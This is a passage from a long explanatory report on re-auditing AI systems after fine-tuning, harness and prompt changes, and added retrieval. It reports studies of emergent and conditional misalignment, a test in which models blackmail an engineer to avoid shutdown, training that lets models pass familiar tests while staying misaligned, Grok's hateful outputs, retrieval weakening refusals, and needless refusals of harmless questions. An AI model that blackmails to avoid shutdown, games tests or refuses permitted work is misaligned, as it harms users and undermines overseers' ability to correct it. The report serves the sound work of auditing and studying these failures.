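| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Eleven of the sixteen figures went up, eight of them by less than three points. The two large increases, for the Qwen models after multiple-choice training, are probably misleading, because those models had learned to answer with a single letter and did so even when asked for something dangerous. In a sample from the smaller Qwen model, Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether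 the answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score.

The results of the two Canadian studies differ partly because Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied, while the later study mainly counted harmful content. A model can engage with an unsafe request without writing anything harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-3.2-1B during training on Alpaca, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall. Results also depended on the prompts. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model after training on the same maths problems. An auditor has to specify the test before judging whether such an update made the model less safe.

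Results for specialised models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical model broke safety rules less often in seven pairs, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points in its favour was not significant (p = 0.451). Whether the medical model was safer depended on the developer, so a hospital can't rely on the average to judge the model it uses. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe.

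Some methods limit the damage by constraining the updates. SafeLoRA compares a safety-trained model with its base model to find the directions in the weights associated with safety. When an update departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this cut harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. But for Qwen-3-8B on science, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful responses (9.7% against 5.7%). The method in *RefusalGuard*, which also constrains updates, preserved much more safety than ordinary LoRA after maths training.

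In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than thirty repair methods in one software library. They point out that only whoever still controls the fine-tuning can use constrained training. Their library also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Without this check, a repair that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect safety score.

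### Emergent misalignment

An update can also leave refusals intact and damage something else. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The full account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. Such a run takes very little computing power, which is the measure EU rules use to decide when modifying a model creates new duties.

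The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as recommending harmful acts or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

Three controls help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the broad misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A third set of models, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply but did not misbehave more widely. The insecure-code models, by contrast, typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so a re-audit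 that measured only refusals could have passed them.

Later work found the effect less general than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models on 240 prompts, comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect with both random seeds. They also note that Betley and colleagues had selected their eight original questions after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight. A 2025 replication by Dickson found rates well under 1% in open models, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

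Surface features of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping fine-tuning early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the last copy without significant misalignment had, on average, already learned 93% of the task. Betley and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and concluded that skill and misalignment were too closely linked for early stopping to be a simple fix. Early stopping may even be harmful with innocuous data, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the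 data and recovered later. Outsiders can't get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

The broadest comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on prompts outside the training domain. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to increase:

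$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model deceives in half of the cases before training and Δ is 0.31, it deceives in about 66% afterwards.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, perhaps because developers have made models more robust. But Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B scored low because their training method left much of the network untouched, owing to the model's unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven points of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect this loss. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero, which is reassuring for customers whose data is sound.

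The most useful result for auditors is that the original eight questions, which many studies still use, ranked models well by overall damage but often missed which behaviour had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong maths answers also produced a score of zero but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

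### Clean results on familiar questions

An attempted fix can also make a model pass the standard questions while leaving it misaligned on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing the bad data with good data or training on good examples afterwards. The remedies worked on the usual questions. With 20% insecure code in the mix, for instance, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like code.

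The cue can be ordinary. Another experiment trained a GPT-4o model on recipes, of which only those for fish dishes were harmful. The model never gave a misaligned reply to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so in 8.7% of replies when the trip was a fishing trip. The remedies still often reduced the misbehaviour when the cue was present. These experiments are small and artificial, and don't show how often such hidden conditions arise in commercial models.

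Anthropic ran into a related problem in its own safety training. One of its tests puts a model in charge of tasks at a fictional company and gives it an opportunity to do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three such scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to lower that rate.

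Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 generated scenarios that resembled the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

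A dataset in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked better, though it contained no agents, tools or threats of shutdown. With about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million, it improved the test result as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, and the model trained on it also did better on the separate audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

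Released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways. All the tests are Anthropic's own, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

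### Re-audits with old questions

Facchini's comparison depended on reusing the questions from the first audit to measure change. This method becomes misleading once a provider has seen the result and trained against it, even if the provider did not intend to cheat. Anthropic, for example, found a failure and tried to correct it, which is what an audit is supposed to encourage.

A second set of questions can separate a general improvement from one that is specific to the test. Let a be the failure rate on the published questions and b the rate on comparable questions that the auditor has kept back, with 0 for the first audit and 1 for the second. The part of the improvement that appears only on the published questions is

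$$(a_0 - a_1) - (b_0 - b_1)$$

If failures fall from 22% to 3% on the published questions but only from 20% to 18% on the unpublished ones, then 17 of the 19 percentage points of improvement are specific to the published questions, allowing for chance variation.

The auditor should run both sets of questions at the first audit, because the old model may be unavailable by the second, as most of Facchini's were. The questions can't be kept fully secret if the model is rented, because they all pass through the provider's servers.

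The unpublished questions should also differ in kind from the published ones. Work by Domingues and colleagues is a reason to score behaviours such as deception and discrimination separately, and work by Dubiński and colleagues is a reason to vary the format. An auditor rarely knows what a provider trained on and so can't guess every cue, but can at least use the formats that occur in the deployed system. For the retailer's assistant, these would include order records, replies from the refund tool and plain chat. The re-audit should also include open-ended sessions with experienced testers, because such sessions gave the only warning about GPT-4o.

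The old questions are still useful for detecting deterioration. Providers have reason to train a model to pass a known test but not to fail it, so a clear drop in score is stronger evidence of a real change than a clear rise.

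## Claude Code in spring 2026: the same weights, different behaviour

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic described one case on 23 April 2026 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code is a harness, which is software that sends the user's instructions and files to a Claude model and carries out the edits and commands that the model returns. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in this software. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, but not the API.

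### A lower default for effort

A setting called effort controls how much work a Claude model puts into a request, without changing the model's weights. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), effort affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code requested high effort by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable.

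Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News, as bcherny, that a dialog had announced the change and let users opt out. People soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium effort, and on 7 April it restored the old default. An audit of Claude Code at high effort would have described a setting that most users no longer used, although anyone could still select it.

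### Reasoning deleted on every turn

A model keeps nothing between API calls, so Claude Code resends the conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning about why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers cache this text to make repeated requests cheaper, but they drop it after a period of inactivity and must process everything again on the next request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context who returns after an hour can use up a significant share of a usage limit with one message.

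On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn and retained only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast.

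The bug affected people who resumed old sessions with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It had gone undetected in human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, made it hard to reproduce. Working from users' reports, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

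Some users routinely resumed old sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when the post-mortem appeared, and estimated spending more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

### A brevity instruction

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length. To counter this, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing.

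While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations (removing lines from the prompt to see what each one does) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 70% of its test tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. If each version attempts n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

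$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33}{n}}$$

With 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the drop itself. To detect the drop four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need about 3,800 tasks, or fewer if both attempt the same ones. The earlier tests that found no problem were weak evidence of safety unless they were very large. For the same reason, one bad result among many evaluations could be partly chance. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size, but removing one line had little downside, so it was sensible to act without more proof.

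InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the user quoted the words "short and concise", which is not the wording Anthropic gave, so the quote may have come from a different line.

### Why the decline looked vague

Claude Code's configuration changed six times in 47 days. The table shows what users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got if they kept the default settings.

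| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning after an idle hour | Brevity line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | Kept | No |
| 4–26 March | Medium | Kept | No |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium | Deleted every turn | No |
| 7–10 April | High | Deleted every turn | No |
| 10–16 April | High | Kept | No |
| 16–20 April | High | Kept | Yes |
| After 20 April | High | Kept | No |

On 1 April, someone who kept the default effort setting and returned to the previous day's session would have met both problems, while someone using the same model with effort set to high and a new session for every task would have noticed neither. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

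Averages hide this kind of fault. If a share s of sessions has the fault and the success rate in those sessions falls by δ, the overall success rate falls by only

$$s\,\delta$$

For example, if the deletion bug affected 10% of sessions and lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points, the average across all sessions would fall by 2 points. Users in the affected sessions would rightly say that the product had become much worse.

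Opus 4.7 launched on the same day that the brevity line was added. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that users called the new model worse than its predecessor. For the first four days, anyone who used it in Claude Code also had the brevity line, so complaints from those days could be due to the model, the prompt or both.

Users with detailed logs could see more of the change. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and InfoQ reports that they showed shallower reasoning and a shift from researching first to editing first. Lost reasoning could explain this, and so could lower effort, which makes Claude read fewer files. But Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis, and logs of ordinary work also reflect changes in the tasks.

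### What an API audit would have missed

An auditor who calls Opus 4.6 through the API supplies the system prompt, chooses the effort level and manages the conversation history, so none of the three changes would have affected the audit. Its results on 1 March and 1 April would have been the same, apart from chance, and correct, because nothing behind the API had changed. Facchini's definition of temporal validity covers only the model identifier, so the audit would still have counted as valid while Claude Code behaved differently for its users. Methods that detect a changed model by querying its API, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), would also have found nothing.

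Testing Claude Code itself would have been better, as long as the auditor used the public version with its default settings. But most automated tests start a new session and run it to the end without a break. The deletion bug appeared only after an idle hour, so 10,000 such tests could have missed it. To catch it, an auditor would have had to include a session that was left idle for an hour and then resumed, as real users do.

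An audit's findings also depend on its date. Auditors who tested on 1 March and 12 April would have found the same configuration both times, even though users had a worse product for most of the time between. A monthly test on a random day would have had about a 13% chance of falling within the four days when the brevity line was in place.

A harness can also choose which model does the work, and an audit of Opus doesn't cover tasks that the harness passes to Haiku, a cheaper model. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude Code did this more often than they expected, and that they could see it only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person working interactively can correct a poor answer, whereas in an automated pipeline the problem may not show up until several tasks later.

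### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

An API audit has a better chance of detecting faults on the model's servers. Anthropic had three of these in August and September 2025, again without any change to the weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's explanation:

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
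- A misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September.
- A compiler bug on the same kind of chip interfered with the selection of likely next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API, Claude Code and the Claude website among the affected products. An API audit could therefore have caught these faults, but only with luck or a great many requests. The degradation of Sonnet 4 began on 5 August and affected only a small percentage of requests until the end of the month. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, a 20-point fall on those requests would have lowered the average score by only about 3 points. Anthropic said that detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs, as it did again in 2026.

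### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

Anthropic's post-mortem describes how Claude Code got worse at coding. It has no measurements of refusals or harmful output, so it doesn't show whether safety changed. Grok, a chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X, provides evidence that changes outside the weights can also make a system less safe. Its developer, xAI, blamed two serious failures in 2025 on the chatbot's instructions.

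According to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts.

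Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. Like Anthropic, xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible, which Willison (2025) quotes. The lines instructed Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them is an instruction to produce hateful content, so a reviewer could easily have approved them.

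Publishing the prompts, as xAI had promised in May, was of limited use here because the July fault was in code that inserted other instructions. A visible change could even have misled investigators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had also recently told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, but that line isn't among those xAI blamed.

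The Grok evidence is less precise than Anthropic's. The public statements don't include the share of replies that were harmful, and Elon Musk, xAI's owner, also blamed the failure on the bot being too compliant with users' prompts. Still, the failure was severe and began with a software update, so a safety audit of the model alone would probably have missed it.

### Anthropic's new controls

After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model separately and to continue the line-by-line ablations. It told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model, which would have kept the brevity instruction out of the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also promised a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence, and said more employees would use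 exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

These measures fit the failures well, but ablations can miss some harmful lines. If two lines both push the model towards answers that are too short, removing only one may change little, so both can look harmless.

Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the deletion bug. Given the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6, so Anthropic decided to give the tool access to more repositories. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

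The company's record gives some reason for doubt. After the 2025 faults, it promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places, but six months later its evaluations did not initially reproduce the Claude Code problems. The programmer Mike Hearn had criticized the 2025 plan for relying on evaluations when unit tests seemed to be missing. The company did have unit tests in 2026, but they did not catch the deletion bug.

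There is little later evidence on the new controls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code and that, according to Anthropic, nobody has a complete picture of the codebase in mind. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, but the deletion bug had also passed several reviews. Maier describes new complaints after the release of Opus 5 in July, including that it rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Those complaints arrived with a new model, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic now catches bad changes to the harness. There appear to be no public figures on how many such changes the new controls have stopped.

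## Adding retrieval to a model that was tested without it

Claude Code and Grok both changed because someone edited software or instructions. Connecting a model to a collection of documents changes much more of its input. Suppose the retailer's assistant passes an audit without retrieval in March, then gets access to the company's documents in April and web search in May. Its weights stay the same, but most questions now reach the model with text that the auditor never saw.

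In several experiments with harmful requests, most models refused less often once they had retrieval, even though answering from approved documents should make a model less likely to invent things. Researchers disagree about the cause, which auditors need to know to choose their tests.

### Where the pipeline can change

Before any customer asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, called chunks, and builds a searchable index. Many systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks whether an opened battery can go back, the system takes five steps:

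1. It forms a search query from the customer's words, or the model rewrites them.
2. It compares the query with the passages in the index.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best k.
4. It inserts these into the prompt, often with an instruction to answer only from them.
5. The model writes the answer.

A common score for the comparison is the cosine similarity between the query's embedding e(q) and the passage's embedding e(c):

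$$\text{sim}(q,c) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(c)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(c)\rVert}$$

Only the k highest-scoring results go into the prompt, so a new document can push out an old one that is still in the collection. A new embedding model changes every score. Splitting documents into different chunks, using a new ranking method or increasing k also changes what the model reads. With live web search, the collection changes without any action by the deployer.

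*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) measured how often such changes break answers. The researchers took 300 questions from each of five datasets, four of them financial. The system had answered each question correctly in ten trials with the documents and failed in ten trials without them. The researchers then made one change at a time. The answer should have stayed the same if the necessary facts were still there, and should have reflected any change in those facts. The table gives the share of answers that broke this rule, from the least to the most affected dataset.

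| Change | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Larger embedding model | 0–13.6% |
| Three passages instead of one | 2.1–9.3% |
| Chunks split in two | 5.0–14.7% |
| Chunk boundaries shifted | 7.3–11.0% |
| Off-topic sentences added to documents | 2.9–11.4% |
| A contradicting passage added | 11.5–27.6% |

Replacing the embedding model broke no answers in one dataset but about one in seven in another, so a deployer can't assume a routine upgrade is harmless. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because a question the system gets right 97% of the time still passes all ten trials about three times in four. The system also retrieved only one passage by default, which probably made it more fragile than most products.

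### Lower refusal rates

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) was the first large study of retrieval and harmful requests. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) It tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and used Llama Guard 2 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they appeared in all 16 risk categories instead of seven.

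Harmful documents explain little of this. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 7.9% of the time with safe paragraphs and 31.5% of the time when at least one was unsafe, which gives an overall rate of

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%$$

If a deployer removed every unsafe paragraph, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%, 26 times the rate without retrieval. Even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour substantially, and adding more generally made the behaviour worse.

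In a sample of these cases, the models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways. One used a document about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the models added harmful information that wasn't in the documents, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over because summarizing sources is too different from the situations it covers.

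Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, rising from 0.3% to about 1%. Gemma-7B also looked stable, but this was because it used documents poorly and refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) extended testing from Wikipedia to the live web. They gave five fairly small models a search tool to use when they chose. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in one of the two harmful sets. Both kinds of search used the same agent software.

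| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 |

Most of the drop in refusals came from adding Wikipedia. The differences between Wikipedia and the web are mostly within the margins of error, which range from 6 to 12 points. When instructed to consider safety before searching and again before answering, the Llama model with web access refused 79% of these requests, close to its original 82%, but Mistral showed no such recovery.

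*SafeSearch* (2025) found that the harmful-answer rate of the safest model tested rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when the model could search. Systems that always added documents were typically worse than those that let the model decide.

### Presence or relevance

Yu and colleagues concluded that the presence of retrieved text is enough to cause the loss of safety. Using the Llama model, they compared one search for one document with up to four searches for ten documents each. The longer search lowered refusals only slightly further. Better search queries, which tripled the share of relevant documents found on a separate test, didn't make safety worse and sometimes improved it slightly.

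But every search in this experiment started from the harmful request, so even the poor searches probably returned text on the same subject. Varying search depth and accuracy therefore can't separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of adding any text at all. Separating them requires a control with irrelevant documents.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared how models answered harmful requests with and without retrieved web pages. The researchers saved 1,405 pages related to 320 harmful requests, so that changes on the web couldn't affect the comparison. Eight open models fetched the saved pages with a tool, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one, so adding a page did not by itself raise the score.

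Relevant pages did so even when they argued against the harmful act, and the average with such pages was 2.25. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one when given a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting incidents. The page often didn't contain the harmful details in such answers, and masking its topical keywords restored refusals. Nawal and colleagues infer that relevant text activates harmful knowledge the model already has.

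The way the text reached the model also mattered. The average was 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same pages into the prompt instead of having the model fetch them, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it saw the harmful request. So a deployer could change refusals just by moving the same documents from the prompt to a tool.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions, distinguishing retrieved text that is relevant to the question from text that contains the answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the correct harmful answer.

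| Model | No documents | Random | On topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so the researchers also had three safety classifiers judge the responses. By that measure, on-topic documents without the answer left Gemma, Llama and Ministral about as safe as before, or safer. Phi became slightly less safe, and Qwen clearly less safe.

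The two studies agree on the three models they share, although this result seems to contradict the finding about relevance. With pages that argued against the harmful act, Nawal and colleagues measured a fall from 2.02 to 1.97 for Gemma-3-12B, and rises from 1.76 to 1.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.97 to 2.90 for Qwen2.5-7B. Relevance matters, but its effect depends heavily on the model. The four versions of Qwen2.5 among their eight models rose by 0.70 on average and the other four models by 0.20, so the choice of models accounts for much of the headline effect.

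The irrelevant-document control could also hide a small harmful effect of added text, because a model told to answer from an irrelevant page may refuse only because the answer isn't there. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, many refusals with random documents were of the form "the documents don't say", which is a failure to find the answer rather than an objection to giving it. Nawal and colleagues likewise asked for answers based on the page. A better control would add irrelevant text without telling the model to rely on it.

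The choice of classifier also affects the results. On financial crimes, one of the three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged 0.8% of responses and another flagged 23.0%. The overall trends were similar for all three, but an auditor who changed classifiers between two audits could mistake the difference for a change in the system. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also ran the benchmark only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

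### Needless refusals

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions together with sets of three, five or seven passages, many of which included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose with the number of harmful passages and were most common for chemistry.

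Few real collections contain this much harmful text, so 53.4% is not an estimate for ordinary products. But if a retailer indexes customer reviews, its assistant could refuse to explain how to use a drain cleaner because a reviewer had described a dangerous mixture.

Some systems deliberately use retrieval to strengthen refusals. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a method called RAG-Pref against attacks that work through a model's tools. On average, refusal rates were 2.8 times those with standard retrieval. Retrieval can therefore make a system more or less likely to refuse, depending on the retrieved text, the request and the model.

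### Models of 2026

The evidence is weakest for the models most people now use. *RAG-Safety-Bench* dates from September 2026 but covers only small open models, because sending its harmful questions to commercial models would have broken the providers' terms of service. Other independent auditors face the same obstacle.

Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Pages arguing against the harmful act raised the score by only 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. The rise was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger safety training seems to reduce the effect but doesn't reliably remove it.

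Newer models may also give less weight to what a search tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned a message saying it could not support an answer. On unanswerable questions, this message more than tripled how often Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory instead, and the paper recommends putting the instruction in their system prompt. If these models also give retrieved text less weight when a request is harmful, retrieval should weaken their refusals less, but this is a guess because the experiment used factual questions. Adding retrieval is likely to make many small open models refuse less often, but its effect on the strongest models of 2026 is unknown.

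### A collection that keeps changing

All of this evidence concerns what happens when a deployer switches retrieval on or supplies different text. There is much less evidence on whether behaviour keeps changing as documents are added or removed.

The best controlled experiment is by Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*. They expanded a collection of web pages from one part to seven while keeping the model name, prompt, search method and number of passages fixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 400 factual questions twice with each collection. A DeepSeek model also judged whether two answers meant the same thing, without knowing which collection each came from. The researchers then subtracted ordinary variation from the total:

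$$21.125\% - 10.875\% = 10.25\ \text{percentage points}$$

The first figure is how often answers from different collections disagreed, and the second is how often two answers from the same collection disagreed. About half of the apparent change was therefore due to chance.

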